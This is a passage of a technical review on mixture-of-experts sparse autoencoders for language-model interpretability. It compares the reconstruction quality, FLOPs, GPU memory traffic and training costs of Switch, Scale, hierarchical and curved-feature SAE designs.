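The main experiments used layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Mudide and colleagues trained each SAE for 100,000 steps on batches of 8,192 activations, or about 820 million tokens of web text. They measured reconstruction error and recovered loss, which is how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. A recovered loss of 1 means the predictions are as good as before, and 0 means they are as bad as if the activation had been set to zero.

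In the FLOP-matched tests, each expert was as large as the flat SAE, with 24,576 features, so Switch SAEs with two, four and eight experts had between 49,152 and 196,608 features. All three beat the flat top-k SAE on both measures across a range of sparsity levels, and more experts gave better results. They needed fewer than 20,000 training steps to reach the error that the flat SAE reached after 100,000. Across SAEs of different sizes, Switch SAEs reached the same error as flat ones with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

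The objections to the 128-fold figure barely affect these comparisons. With eight experts of 24,576 features, the router adds about 0.1% to the compute of a sparse training step. The decoder and the gradients require the same compute in both designs, so counting them as dense or sparse makes no difference.

Training length is a bigger concern, because each of eight experts receives only about an eighth of the activations. If the rule that Gao and colleagues found for flat SAEs on GPT-4 also holds here, an SAE with eight times as many features would need about 3.9 times as many tokens to converge, and one with 128 times as many features would need about 23 times as many tokens. A Switch SAE can therefore match a flat one in FLOPs per activation and still need far more compute to finish training. On GPT-2, however, it was ahead of the flat SAE well before then, which matters most to someone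 with a fixed amount of compute.

In a FLOP-matched test in *Beyond Redundancy*, by contrast, a Switch SAE failed to beat a flat top-k SAE despite having 32 times as many features. This Switch SAE also had 24,576 features for layer 8 of GPT-2, but they were split into 32 experts of 768 features each, and the flat SAE had 768 features in total. On biomedical questions, a kind of text outside the training data, the Switch SAE did even worse when 32 or more features were active.

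The size of the experts may explain the disagreement. Some features are useful for almost any activation, so every expert needs its own copy of them. A few hundred such features would take up little of an expert with room for 24,576 features, but a large part of one with room for 768. The Switch SAE was also a baseline for a competing design in that paper, so its training was probably tuned less carefully than in the original experiments.

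### Results at equal width

In the width-matched tests, Mudide and colleagues kept the total at 24,576 features and divided them among 16 to 128 experts. The flat top-k SAE reconstructed better than every Switch SAE. Some Switch SAEs did beat the ReLU SAE, which penalizes total activation, and the Gated SAE, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Neither of these older designs fixes the number of active features.

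| Experts | Features per expert | Saving, dense formula | Saving, sparse training step at k = 64 | Older designs beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,536 | 16-fold | 13-fold | Gated, on both measures |
| 32 | 768 | 31-fold | 22-fold | Gated, on recovered loss |
| 64 | 384 | 59-fold | 30-fold | ReLU, on both measures |
| 128 | 192 | 96-fold | 30-fold | ReLU, on recovered loss and mostly on error |

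By the sparse count, training the SAE with 128 experts takes as much compute as training the one with 64, because each expert has 192 fewer features but the three router products together grow by the same amount. The reconstructions of the SAE with 128 experts also compare less well with those of the older designs.

The exception for 128 experts came at k = 192. Each expert had only 192 features, so the top-k step kept all of them. The Switch SAEs did best when few features were active. Mudide and colleagues take this as a sign that an activation's most important features tend to belong to the same expert.

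The gap between Switch and flat SAEs of equal width depends on the model and on where in the model the activations come from. On Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, Mudide and colleagues report an explained variance of 0.955 for the Switch SAE and 0.961 for the flat one, so the Switch SAE left about 15% more of the variance unexplained (0.045 against 0.039). The Switch SAE lost much more at the outputs of some MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately and add their output to the activation vector. Results from one site are therefore weak evidence of how well a Switch SAE will do at another.

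### Why experts duplicate features

Two features in a Switch SAE can be active together only if they belong to the same expert, whereas a flat SAE allows any pair. With 128 experts of equal size, this restriction rules out more than 99% of feature pairs.

Text inside quotation marks appears in court reports, novels and football news, which the router may send to three different experts. An activation from a quoted sentence in a court report needs both a quotation feature and some legal features, so the expert for legal text needs its own quotation feature. The experts for novels and football also need one. A feature for a particular legal doctrine needs only one copy, as long as the router sends all the relevant text to the same expert.

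The most frequent features should have the most copies. The token-position features that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are likely examples, since every token has a position. An expert without such a feature could not reconstruct that part of the activation.

Mudide and colleagues looked for this by comparing the directions of features in different experts, and found that about 5% to 10% of features were near-duplicates. A small number of universal features could produce that figure in a narrow SAE. If every expert had a copy of the same 15 features, the copies would take up 8% of a dictionary with 128 experts of 192 features each, but only 1% with 16 experts of 1,536. In the running example with 128 experts, they would take up about 0.01%. Direct copies of the most common features should therefore matter less in very wide dictionaries, although copies of features useful to only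 some experts could still add up.

Duplicates alone probably don't explain the losses at equal width. If 10% of the features were redundant, about 22,000 distinct features would remain, and a flat SAE of that width would be only slightly worse than one with 24,576. Some loss occurs when the router picks an expert that lacks a feature needed to reconstruct the activation, because the other experts' features can't contribute. Experts may also learn slightly different versions of the same feature, each adapted to a different kind of text, which a test for near-identical directions would miss.

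*Beyond Redundancy* gives redundancy a larger role. The paper counts a feature as redundant if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of any other feature, and finds a high proportion of such features when only one expert is active. In that setting, the router also spread 1,500 past-tense verbs fairly evenly across the experts, so many experts would have needed features for the same grammatical form. Activating several experts per input reduced the redundancy but required scoring more features.

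Duplicates also make the dictionary harder to use. Someone who wants to suppress a concept has to find its copy in every expert, because switching off one copy affects only the activations that the router sends to that expert. Counting how often a concept occurs also means adding up the occurrences of every copy. Even so, Mudide and colleagues found individual Switch SAE features about as easy to interpret as those of other designs.

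### Using a language model's own router

If the router's choices are part of the trouble, a better router should help. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) uses the language model's own router, so the SAE has none to train. The model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, is itself a mixture of experts and sends each token to eight of the 128 experts in a layer. Each expert has its own small dictionary of 512 features, and when the model runs an expert, the SAE reconstructs that expert's output from its dictionary alone.

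The full SAE has 65,536 features but scores only 4,096 of them per token and keeps 32. After training on 10 million tokens, it explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. Bistras and Johnson compared it with an SAE that had the same number of features in eight large dictionaries, one for each place in the router's ranking. The second SAE scored all 65,536 features per token and explained 48.1%. The first SAE explained more variance while scoring one sixteenth as many features because the features it scored were more relevant, but it didn't train any faster.

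Another control kept the 128 small dictionaries but reshuffled which expert used which dictionary for every text sequence. It did the same arithmetic but explained only 38.7%. Dividing a dictionary into small parts is therefore harmful unless similar activations keep going to the same part.

This is a more favourable setting than the usual one for a Switch SAE. Each expert in the Gemma layer can write to at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, so knowing which expert ran already narrows down where its output lies. Ordinary activations combine the outputs of many parts of the model, so they have no such expert label. Bistras and Johnson also tested only one layer with a short training run. They haven't yet compared the model's router with a learned one over the same dictionaries, so it isn't clear whether the model's router chooses better than a Switch SAE's router would or only avoids the compute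 of running a separate one.

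## From fewer operations to less time

A Switch SAE saves time only if the software skips the experts that the router didn't choose, and the first released version apparently didn't. After Mudide and colleagues introduced the design in a July 2024 blog post, a reader looked at the training code, which seemed to run every activation through the whole encoder and then mask the scores of the unchosen experts. If so, training used far more FLOPs than the post's graphs showed.

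Masking and skipping give the same reconstructions, so the results on quality stand. The FLOP comparisons, however, apply only to code that skips the unselected experts. The released code, which masks them instead, would have saved nothing. In the equal-width test with 128 experts, it would have scored all 24,576 features, as a flat SAE does. In the FLOP-matched test with eight experts, it would have scored 196,608 features, eight times as many as the flat SAE. That Switch SAE reached the flat SAE's final error in a fifth of the steps, so with masking it would have needed about 1.6 times as much encoder arithmetic as the flat SAE.

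The reader also asked whether Switch SAEs had trained faster in wall-clock time. Mudide replied that flat SAEs took substantially longer to train as they got wider, which suggested that the encoder was a major bottleneck. The slowdown could also come from the optimizer, whose memory traffic grows with width too. Mudide said that a version with experts on separate GPUs was in progress, but gave no training time for a Switch SAE. The June 2025 revision of the paper by Mudide and colleagues still reports FLOPs instead of training times.

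### Sending activations to their experts

Code that skips the unchosen experts needs a dispatch step. For each batch, the software does the following:

1. Sort the activations by chosen expert, so that each expert's share sits together in memory.
2. Fit each share to the shape the GPU routine needs, by padding it with zeros or dropping the overflow.
3. Run each expert on its own share.
4. Return the reconstructions to their original order and multiply each by its router probability.

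The sorting takes little time in a wide SAE. A batch in the running example is 134 megabytes, about 1/2,000 of the encoder's size. The harder part is running many experts at once when each has a different number of activations.

The simplest method is a loop that runs one expert after another. Ewington-Pitsos, another commenter on the blog post, found a loop much more efficient than ordinary dense multiplication for wide SAEs and large batches. The loop also beat a batched version that made a separate copy of the chosen expert's weights for every activation. With 64 experts in the running example, those copies would take up 35 terabytes.

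A loop works badly when the experts are small, because the launches take up most of the time. At five microseconds each, as assumed earlier, 128 launches take 0.64 milliseconds. The entire flat encoder for 24,576 GPT-2 features and a batch of 8,192 needs about 0.3 milliseconds at an H100's peak rate, so the loop would be slower than the flat encoder.

Padded batches avoid the loop by running all the experts in a single operation, which requires every share to have the same size. Fedus and colleagues set that size in advance:

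expert capacity = (activations in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

A capacity factor above 1 leaves spare room for popular experts but adds padding to the others. Activations beyond an expert's capacity skip the expert layer. In a language model they continue to the next layer through a connection that bypasses the experts, but an SAE has no bypass. A dropped activation would have no active features, and its reconstruction would be the offset b_pre alone. Training could leave dropped activations out of the loss, but someone searching for examples of a feature would miss them.

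Fedus and colleagues typically dropped under 1% of tokens. *MegaBlocks* (Gale, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) found that dropping tokens did more harm. Its 64-expert language model's validation loss was 0.15 lower than a dense model's with a capacity factor of 1, and 0.26 lower when it dropped no tokens. Padding to avoid drops more than doubled the arithmetic in the expert layers.

MegaBlocks removes the fixed capacity by treating all the experts' products as one large block-sparse matrix. It computes only the 128-by-128 tiles that contain activations, so each expert's share needs padding only to the next multiple of 128. With evenly loaded experts, its kernels ran at 98.6% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard batched routine. On eight A100 GPUs, it trained language models 1.4 to 4.4 times as fast as a system that used padding to avoid drops, partly because the padding took up memory and forced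 that system to use smaller batches. Compared with the best settings that allowed drops, MegaBlocks was 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

### Too few activations per expert

Gale and colleagues expected each expert to receive thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. In an SAE, each expert can receive far fewer activations. The table shows how a batch of 8,192 activations is split among the experts of the running example, assuming that the router picks experts uniformly at random.

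| | 64 experts | 4,096 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Features per expert | 262,144 | 4,096 |
| Average activations per expert | 128 | 2 |
| Activations dropped at a capacity factor of 1 | 3.5% | 27% |
| Capacity factor that usually avoids drops | about 1.2 | about 4.5 |
| Rows computed per activation with 128-row tiles | 1.5 | 55 |
| FLOPs per byte of encoder weights | 128 | about 2 |

With 64 experts, each expert receives 128 activations on average, which fill one tile exactly, but nearly half the experts receive slightly more and need a second tile. Gale and colleagues suggest smaller tiles for small batches. Tiles with 64 rows would cut the padding here from 48% to 24%.

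With 4,096 experts, about 550 receive no inputs, and most of the others fill only two or three rows of a tile. Padding raises the arithmetic to 55 times the FLOP formula's count, which reduces the experts' saving from 4,096-fold to 74-fold.

The last row of the table has a bigger effect on time. On the GPU assumed earlier, which performs 300 FLOPs in the time it takes to fetch a byte, an expert needs about 300 activations before arithmetic takes longer than reading its weights. A batch of 8,192 has enough for only 27 experts. With 64 experts, the encoder runs about 27 times as fast as a flat one. With 4,096, it runs at most 32 times as fast, and the small further gain comes from not reading the idle experts' weights. The padding adds almost no time in either case, because the arithmetic units would otherwise be unused while the weights are read.

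Very small experts also run inefficiently outside SAEs. *Dynamic Mixture-of-Experts for Visual Autoregressive Model* (2025) describes an image generator that produced its best images with 512 experts of size 8. Because the GPU incurs overhead for each expert, only experts of size 128 or more saved time, so the researchers settled for 32 experts of size 128. The whole model then ran about 12% faster. The gain came from the later stages of generation, which process the most tokens. By comparison, the smallest experts in *Beyond Redundancy* have 96 features each.

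### Reading the weights for one activation or many

In the running example, the GPU has to read all 275 gigabytes of a flat encoder to encode a single activation. With 128 experts, it reads one expert's 2.1 gigabytes and a 2-megabyte router. Larger batches use more experts, and with a large enough batch the GPU reads all of them.

The next table estimates how much faster an encoder with 128 experts runs than a flat SAE's encoder. It assumes the same GPU and random choice of experts, and leaves out launches and padding.

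| Activations processed together | Experts used | Encoder weights read | Speedup over flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 2.1 GB | 128-fold |
| 16 | 12% | 32 GB | 8.5-fold |
| 300 | 90% | 249 GB | 1.1-fold |
| 1,024 | nearly all | 275 GB | 3.4-fold |
| 8,192 | all | 275 GB | 27-fold |
| 131,072 | all | 275 GB | 128-fold |

The speedup is largest for very small and very large batches. A single activation needs only one expert, so memory traffic falls by the same factor as arithmetic. At 300 activations, the GPU reads most of the experts, while the flat encoder's arithmetic still takes no longer than reading its weights, so the speedup is smaller. In larger batches, the flat encoder's time grows in proportion to the batch size, but the Switch SAE's doesn't until each expert has about 300 activations.

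This matters for monitoring a language model as it writes. Mudide and colleagues argued that AI companies may refuse to run SAEs during generation if doing so noticeably slows their models. A model serving one conversation produces one activation per token at the monitored layer. If the model has 70 billion parameters, the GPU reads about 140 gigabytes of weights for each token. A flat SAE would add 275 gigabytes, so generation would take about three times as long. The Switch SAE would add 2.1 gigabytes, or 1.5%.

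A busy server has larger batches because it generates text for many conversations at once. With 300 simultaneous conversations on unrelated subjects, the Switch SAE would take almost as long as the flat one. It would save more time if the conversations were similar, since they would use fewer experts. When the model reads a prompt, unlike when it generates a reply, it processes many of the conversation's tokens together. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the table's method gives a speedup of about 6.7.

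Someone analysing stored activations with a trained SAE can choose the batch size. The software could route millions of activations, sort them by expert, and then load each expert once. Every expert would have plenty of activations to process, so the full 128-fold saving would be achievable.

Training can use large batches too, but it has to update the weights after each one. As described earlier, Adam moves about 3.9 terabytes per step in the running example, and dividing the features among experts doesn't change that. On the assumed GPU, the flat encoder's arithmetic for 8,192 activations takes as long as moving 7.5 terabytes. Counting only the encoder and the optimizer, the two designs compare as follows:

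Flat: 7.5 + 3.9 = 11.4 terabytes

Switch: 0.3 + 3.9 = 4.2 terabytes

The 27-fold speedup of the encoder makes the whole training step 2.7 times as fast. With 131,072 activations per batch, the training step's speedup rises to about 26-fold. Alternatively, at the smaller batch size, an optimizer that updates only the features selected in the current batch, at most 3% of the dictionary, would give a speedup of about 19-fold, but it departs from standard Adam.

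The optimizer takes an even larger share of the time in a FLOP-matched comparison, because the Switch SAE has more parameters. With eight experts of 24,576 features each on GPT-2 small, the optimizer moves about 4.2 gigabytes per step, compared with 0.5 for the flat SAE. On the assumed GPU, moving 4.2 gigabytes takes about four times as long as the encoder's arithmetic.

### One expert per GPU

The running example is too large for one GPU, so its parameters have to be split across several in any case. Expert parallelism gives each GPU one or more whole experts. Fedus and colleagues also divide the batch among the devices, and each device runs the router on its own part. The devices then send each activation to the device that holds its expert, in an exchange known as all-to-all. A second exchange sends the outputs back.

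With 64 experts on 64 GPUs, each GPU starts with 128 activations and sends about 126 of them elsewhere, or 2.1 megabytes. If a flat SAE is split across the same GPUs, each GPU has to score its own features for the whole batch, so it receives the other 8,064 activations, or 132 megabytes. Summing the partial reconstructions adds a similar amount of traffic.

Sending the 2.1 megabytes over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link would take 0.04 milliseconds. An H100-class GPU takes about 1.3 milliseconds to read one expert's encoder weights, so the volume of data is unlikely to be a problem by comparison. The number of messages might be a problem, because each pair of GPUs exchanges only about two activations and every message takes some time to start.

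A Switch SAE could also avoid sending most of the data back from the expert's GPU during training. That GPU already has the original activation, which is the reconstruction target, so it can compute the loss and the expert's gradients itself. It then needs to send back only one number per activation, the gradient for the router's probability. It has to send back the full reconstruction only if a researcher wants to insert it into the language model.

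Uneven load is harder to avoid. The GPUs share a router, so none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. In the running example, an expert can receive up to about 300 activations before its GPU slows down, more than twice the average of 128. But if one expert receives 10% of the batch, or 819 activations, its encoder takes 2.7 times as long as the others. With a batch of 131,072, the average GPU is already limited by arithmetic, so an expert that receives 10% of the batch has an encoder that takes 6.4 times as long as the average one.

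The load-balancing loss reduces this problem on the training text, but it can return on narrower text. With several active experts, the routers in *Beyond Redundancy* sent most of the past-tense verbs mentioned earlier to a small share of the experts. The paper treats this as a sign of useful specialization, but with one expert per GPU, it would leave most GPUs waiting for the few busy ones. Gale and colleagues put eight experts on each GPU in their 64-expert models, so busy and quiet experts on the same GPU can partly offset each other.

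### Measured times

The literature of 2025 and 2026 seems to contain almost no measured training times for expert SAEs. *Beyond Redundancy* gives neither times nor hardware. The most direct evidence is that the SAE Bistras and Johnson built around Gemma's own router trained no faster than its comparison model, even though it scored far fewer features.

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) reports training times for a related design, which replaces one of a language model's MLP layers with many small experts. Training the replacement took about 8.5 hours on a single RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, for each of GPT-2 and Pythia-410m. The paper gives only one indicative time per language model, so it doesn't show whether using experts shortened training.

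Results from other kinds of network give some idea of how much a saving in FLOPs reduces running time. *Mixture of Channel Experts* (2026) describes experts that each use only some of a layer's input channels. This design cut the network's multiplications by 17% to 21% but made it only 4.6% faster. The paper suggests that memory traffic is the reason, since the GPU still has to read the whole input. The replaced operations ran about 20% faster as a group, which implies that they originally took up only about a fifth of the running time.

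In *EntropyMoE* (2026), a mixture-of-experts language model took about twice as long per training step as the dense model it was based on. Replacing its router with one that used a single number per token shortened the step by 8.6%, so most of the slowdown came from something other than the router.

The measurements by Fedus and colleagues are closer to a FLOP-matched test of a Switch SAE. On 32 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips, a dense language model processed 1,600 examples per second. A Switch Transformer with 128 experts and the same FLOPs per token processed 860 to 1,000, depending on the capacity factor, so each step took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long. Even so, the Switch Transformer took 63 to 73 hours to reach a level of quality that took a larger dense model 131 hours. Gale and colleagues likewise found that their mixture-of-experts models reached a given loss 1.8 to 2.4 times as fast as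 dense ones.

If a Switch SAE slowed down by the same factor as the Switch Transformer, its fivefold saving in training steps would become about a 2.7- to 3.1-fold saving in hours. The slowdown could easily be larger, because almost all of a Switch SAE consists of experts, whereas only every other feed-forward layer of the Switch Transformer contained experts and the rest of the model ran at its usual speed.

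## Several experts and two-level selection

A Switch SAE can combine two features only if they belong to the same expert, so its experts end up duplicating common features. *Beyond Redundancy* removes this restriction with the Scale SAE, which uses several experts for each activation:

1. The router scores all N experts and converts the scores to probabilities, as in a Switch SAE.
2. The e experts with the highest probabilities become active.
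3. Each active expert scores all of its features, and one top-k step keeps the k highest scores across all of these experts.
4. Each active expert decodes its surviving features, and the SAE adds up the results, weighted by the router's probabilities.

Writing T for the set of active experts and z_i for the scores that survive in expert i, the reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ_{i∈T} p_i W_dec,i z_i

One expert may supply most of the k features while another supplies none. For a quotation in a court report, the router could pick one expert with quotation features and another with legal features, so the legal expert wouldn't need its own quotation feature.

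The top-k step compares the scores before the router's probabilities weight them. A score of 12 in an expert with probability 0.1 therefore ranks above a score of 10 in an expert with probability 0.5, even though they contribute 1.2 and 5 to the reconstruction. Weighting the scores before selection would take only one multiplication per scored feature.

### The cost of e experts

With e active experts instead of one, the Switch SAE's count of router and encoder multiplications becomes

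(N + eM/N) d

By the same calculation as before, the encoder does the least arithmetic at N = √(eM), where a flat encoder would do ½√(M/e) times as much. Activating four experts instead of one therefore halves the best possible saving. If N stays fixed, the saving shrinks faster, almost in proportion to e. At e = N the SAE scores every feature and also runs the router, so it does slightly more arithmetic than a flat SAE.

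The table applies this to the running example. The speedups assume the same GPU as before and a batch of 8,192 activations spread evenly across the experts.

| Active experts, e | FLOP saving with 128 experts | Encoder speedup with 128 experts | Best number of experts | FLOP saving at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128-fold | 27-fold | 4,096 | 2,048-fold |
| 2 | 64-fold | 27-fold | 5,793 | 1,448-fold |
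| 4 | 32-fold | 27-fold | 8,192 | 1,024-fold |
| 8 | 16-fold | 16-fold | 11,585 | 724-fold |
| 16 | 8-fold | 8-fold | 16,384 | 512-fold |
| 128 | none | none | 46,341 | 181-fold |

With 128 experts, activating up to four takes no more encoder time than activating one. If each activation uses one expert, each expert processes 64 activations on average, and the GPU spends most of its time reading weights. Using four experts raises the average to 256, still below the about 300 at which arithmetic becomes the limit. However, when the SAE processes one activation at a time, each extra expert requires reading another 2.1 gigabytes of weights.

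Doubling both e and N keeps the number of scored features the same and enlarges only the router. It also allows many more combinations of experts. There are 2,016 ways to pick two experts out of 64, and about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to pick eight out of 256.

### Feature scaling

The Scale SAE also rescales each expert's encoder. Write w_ij for the encoder row of feature j in expert i, and w̄_i for the average of that expert's rows. The SAE replaces each row with

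ŵ_ij = w̄_i + (1 + ω)(w_ij − w̄_i)

where ω is a number learned during training. It always settled at a positive value, which exaggerates the differences between features, and it was larger when more experts were active.

Building the rescaled matrix would mean rewriting the whole encoder at every step. The software can avoid this because multiplying the average row by x gives the average of the expert's scores. It can therefore rescale the scores u_ij instead, using their average ū_i:

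û_ij = ū_i + (1 + ω)(u_ij − ū_i)

With ω = 0.5, scores of 2, 4 and 9 become 0.5, 3.5 and 11. This adjustment takes a few operations per score, compared with 2d to compute the score itself.

In the backward pass, even rows whose features weren't selected receive a gradient, because every row of an expert affects the average. For each activation, the part of the gradient that comes through the average is the same for all the expert's rows, so a custom kernel could store it as one vector per expert. Standard code would probably compute a dense gradient.

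Folding ω into the encoder weights after training removes the compute that feature scaling adds. An ordinary encoder could therefore represent exactly the same SAE, so any benefit must come from how scaling changes training.

### Results with one to sixteen active experts

*Beyond Redundancy* tests three versions of the Scale SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2, all with 24,576 features. Every design scores 768 features per activation to keep the arithmetic equal, but this comparison excludes the router's arithmetic, which the last column below adds.

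| Design | Experts | Active experts | Features per expert | Encoder and router multiplications, divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat top-k | none | none | 768 in total | 768 |
| Switch SAE | 32 | 1 | 768 | 800 |
| Scale SAE | 64 | 2 | 384 | 832 |
| Scale SAE | 128 | 4 | 192 | 896 |
| Scale SAE | 256 | 8 | 96 | 1,024 |

The version with eight active experts does a third more arithmetic than the flat SAE in the forward pass. In a training step with sparse kernels and 32 active features, it does about 1.9 times as much, because the router needs three dense products.

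With 32 active features on web text, the Scale SAE's reconstruction error was 37% lower than the next-best design's, and with 64 or 128 it was 42% to 43% lower. The paper's headline figure is a smaller reduction, 24% relative to earlier expert SAEs. On biomedical questions, the Scale SAE had the lowest error in nearly all settings. Its recovered loss there was close to the flat SAE's, slightly worse with four or fewer active features and better with eight or more.

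The flat SAE was a weak baseline because it had only as many features as GPT-2's activation vectors have dimensions, whereas SAEs normally have many times more. The experiments don't include a flat SAE with 24,576 features, so they don't show how much quality the Scale SAE loses by cutting encoder arithmetic roughly 24- to 30-fold at that width.

A separate test varied e, the number of active experts, from 1 to 16. With one active expert, the error was high and training was unstable. Using two mostly solved both problems, and using more helped little. With 16, the model performed much worse at some sparsity levels, but feature scaling largely corrected this and reduced its error by 10.9% on average.

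Part of the gain from a second expert may come from extra arithmetic. The paper's related feature-similarity tests all used 64 experts. If this test did too, going from one active expert to two nearly doubled the encoder's multiplications, from 448d to 832d, and activating 16 required 6,208d. The instability with one expert may also depend on the training settings, since Mudide and colleagues got good results from single-expert SAEs on the same layer.

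The paper reports a 99% reduction in redundant features compared with earlier expert SAEs. With several active experts, features tended to resemble others in the same expert but not those in different experts. Feature scaling more than halved the remaining redundancy when 16 features were active.

Removing duplicates probably accounts for only part of the lower error. Near-duplicates were only a small share of the features in the Switch SAEs that Mudide and colleagues tested. The smaller experts in *Beyond Redundancy* may have had more duplicate features, but combining features from different experts probably also lowers the error.

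Some duplicates remained. For the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, the router selected eight experts, but four of the eight strongest features came from one expert. Two more came from a second expert and both represented Apple the company, so they duplicated each other and had the wrong meaning for the sentence.

### An expert that is always active

Soon after the Switch SAE appeared, a reader suggested keeping one shared expert active for every activation. Very common features would then need only one copy, in that expert. Some mixture-of-experts language models have shared experts, but there seems to be no published test of the idea in an SAE.

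If the shared expert has S features and N other experts divide up the rest, the encoder and router together do

(N + S + (M − S)/N) d

multiplications. In the running example, a shared expert as large as the other 128 would roughly double the arithmetic and cut the saving from 128-fold to about 64-fold. But it could be much smaller, because few features are useful for almost every activation. With 4,096 shared features, the saving would still be 124-fold.

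A large shared expert would also cause delays if each GPU ran one expert. With 64 experts and a batch of 8,192 activations, each ordinary expert receives about 128 activations, while the shared expert receives all 8,192. On the GPU assumed earlier, the shared expert would take about 27 times as long as an ordinary expert of the same size. Splitting its features across all the GPUs would avoid the delay.

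Copies of the most common features take up a noticeable share of a narrow dictionary but almost none of the dictionary in the running example. In a very wide SAE, any benefit would have to come mainly from the router ignoring common features and choosing experts by what is distinctive about each activation.

A Scale SAE could in principle learn a shared expert without being designed to, if its router selected the same expert for every input. The load-balancing loss discourages this, so an expert meant to be shared would have to be exempt from that loss.

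### Parent features that open child autoencoders

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, put the general features in a top level that the SAE scores for every activation. Their hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, gives each of these parent features a small autoencoder of its own for more specific concepts. A "dog" parent might have children for different breeds. The forward pass works as follows:

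1. Score all the parent features and keep the k highest.
2. For each active parent, project x down to a short vector of s numbers.
3. Score the parent's children using this short vector, and keep only the best one.
4. Decode that child into s numbers and project them back up to d dimensions.
5. Add the results for all active parents to the parents' own directions.

With z_j for a parent's score, d_j for its direction and SAE_j for its child autoencoder, the reconstruction is

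x̂ = Σ_{j∈T} [z_j d_j + Π_up,j SAE_j(Π_down,j x)]

where T is now the set of active parents. The parents' scores determine which child autoencoders run, so the H-SAE needs no separate router. Muchane and colleagues also penalize the error that remains when only the parents are used, which gives the parents a reason to be useful features themselves.

Π_down and Π_up are two separately trained matrices with sd numbers each. A parent's projections therefore take s times as much memory as its encoder row and decoder direction. The experiments used s = 4 for parents with 16 children and s = 8 for parents with 64. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, so 16,384 parents give the following counts:

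| | 16 children per parent | 64 children per parent |
|---|---|---|
| Total features | 278,528 | 1,064,960 |
| Weights in the parents | 75 million | 75 million |
| Weights in the projections | 302 million | 604 million |
| Weights in the child autoencoders | 2 million | 17 million |
| Weights in a flat SAE with as many features | 1.3 billion | 4.9 billion |
| Arithmetic added by the children, with 32 active parents | 1.6% | 3.2% |

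A Switch SAE saves only arithmetic, but the H-SAE also saves memory for weights, because all the children of a parent share its projections. However, the children's directions must all lie in the same four- or eight-dimensional subspace, and only one child per parent can be active, so they are much less flexible than the same number of features in a flat SAE.

The running example could have 262,144 parents with 63 children each, again making 16.8 million features. With 32 active parents and s = 8, the encoder would do about 1/64 of the flat SAE's arithmetic. The weights would take 78 gigabytes instead of 550, including 69 for the projections.

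Those projections would add 0.2% to the arithmetic but could add up to 59% to the running time. The assumed GPU must read 262 kilobytes of them for each active parent, or up to 69 gigabytes for a batch of 8,192 activations. It could move 117 gigabytes in the time it takes to score the parents. Sorting activations by parent wouldn't help much, since a batch selects each parent only once on average.

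### Measured quality and hidden costs

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected on Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed activations better than flat top-k SAEs across a range of sizes. They also had less absorption on the first-letter benchmark, and their absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German to look for features that repeat the same concept in different languages. They compared the eight strongest features on the last token of each version, scoring the difference from 0 (identical sets) to 16 (no features in common). The average difference between English and French was 8.4 for the H-SAE and 9.8 for the flat SAE, and the gap between the two SAEs was similar for the other five language pairs.

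The main efficiency claim is that an H-SAE with 64 children per parent matched a flat SAE that used four times as much compute. Since the parents account for nearly all of an H-SAE's arithmetic, the flat SAE presumably had about four times as many features as the H-SAE had parents. If so, each parent and its 64 children matched only about four flat features, but needed about 18d weights compared with 8d. At equal quality, the H-SAE would save arithmetic but use more memory.

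The number of active features also favoured the H-SAE. Both designs selected 32 top-level features, but each of the H-SAE's parents could add a child, giving it up to 64 active features. Allowing the flat SAE 64 active features would have improved its reconstruction with almost no extra arithmetic.

The H-SAE's training loss penalizes overlap between each parent's encoder row and every other parent's decoder direction, and this penalty could take far more compute than the child autoencoders. Comparing all these pairs directly takes m/B times as much arithmetic as scoring the parents for a batch, where m is the number of parents and B is the batch size. With 16,384 parents and the paper's batch size of 32,512, the ratio is about one half, before counting the gradient. In the running example, it would be 32.

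The penalty depends only on the sum of the squared overlaps, so there is a cheaper way to compute it. Stack the encoder rows in a matrix E and the decoder directions, as columns, in a matrix D. Then

‖ED‖² = tr((EᵀE)(DDᵀ))

and the software only has to subtract each parent's overlap with itself. The two matrices in brackets are d-by-d, which reduces the ratio from m/B to 2d/B. That is 14% in the Gemma experiments, but still twice the cost of scoring the parents in the running example. Muchane and colleagues found that the penalty kept nearly all features alive, though they don't consider it essential.

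The paper reports that H-SAEs trained slightly faster than flat SAEs, but it gives no training times. The researchers attribute the difference to the flat SAEs' extra loss for reviving dead features, which their simple code used a lot of memory to compute. A better implementation of that loss might reverse the result.

### Experts for curved features

Some expert designs aim to capture curved or multidimensional concepts rather than to save compute. In SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026, each expert compresses its part of the encoder's output into a few numbers that describe a position on a shape. According to Fel and colleagues, it encodes an activation in three steps:

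1. Multiply the activation by one large encoder matrix, apply a LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values, and divide the result among the experts.
2. Compress each expert's share to b numbers.
3. Keep the experts whose compressed vectors have the largest norms across the whole batch.

Every expert processes every activation before the selection, so SMixAE saves no encoder arithmetic. If each of K experts has h hidden units, the large matrix alone takes Khd multiplications, as many as a flat SAE with Kh features. Selecting across the whole batch also prevents the software from processing the batch in independent chunks.

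Signed scores and group top-k raised SMixAE's recovery from 71% to 85% in the synthetic test. They could also reduce the compute needed for encoding, because using signed scores means removing the LeakyReLU. Without it, the large matrix and the compression are consecutive linear steps, which the software can multiply together in advance. Each expert then needs b encoder rows instead of h, which would be an eightfold reduction when 32 hidden units are compressed to four numbers. The result is an ordinary group-sparse encoder, which still scores every group.

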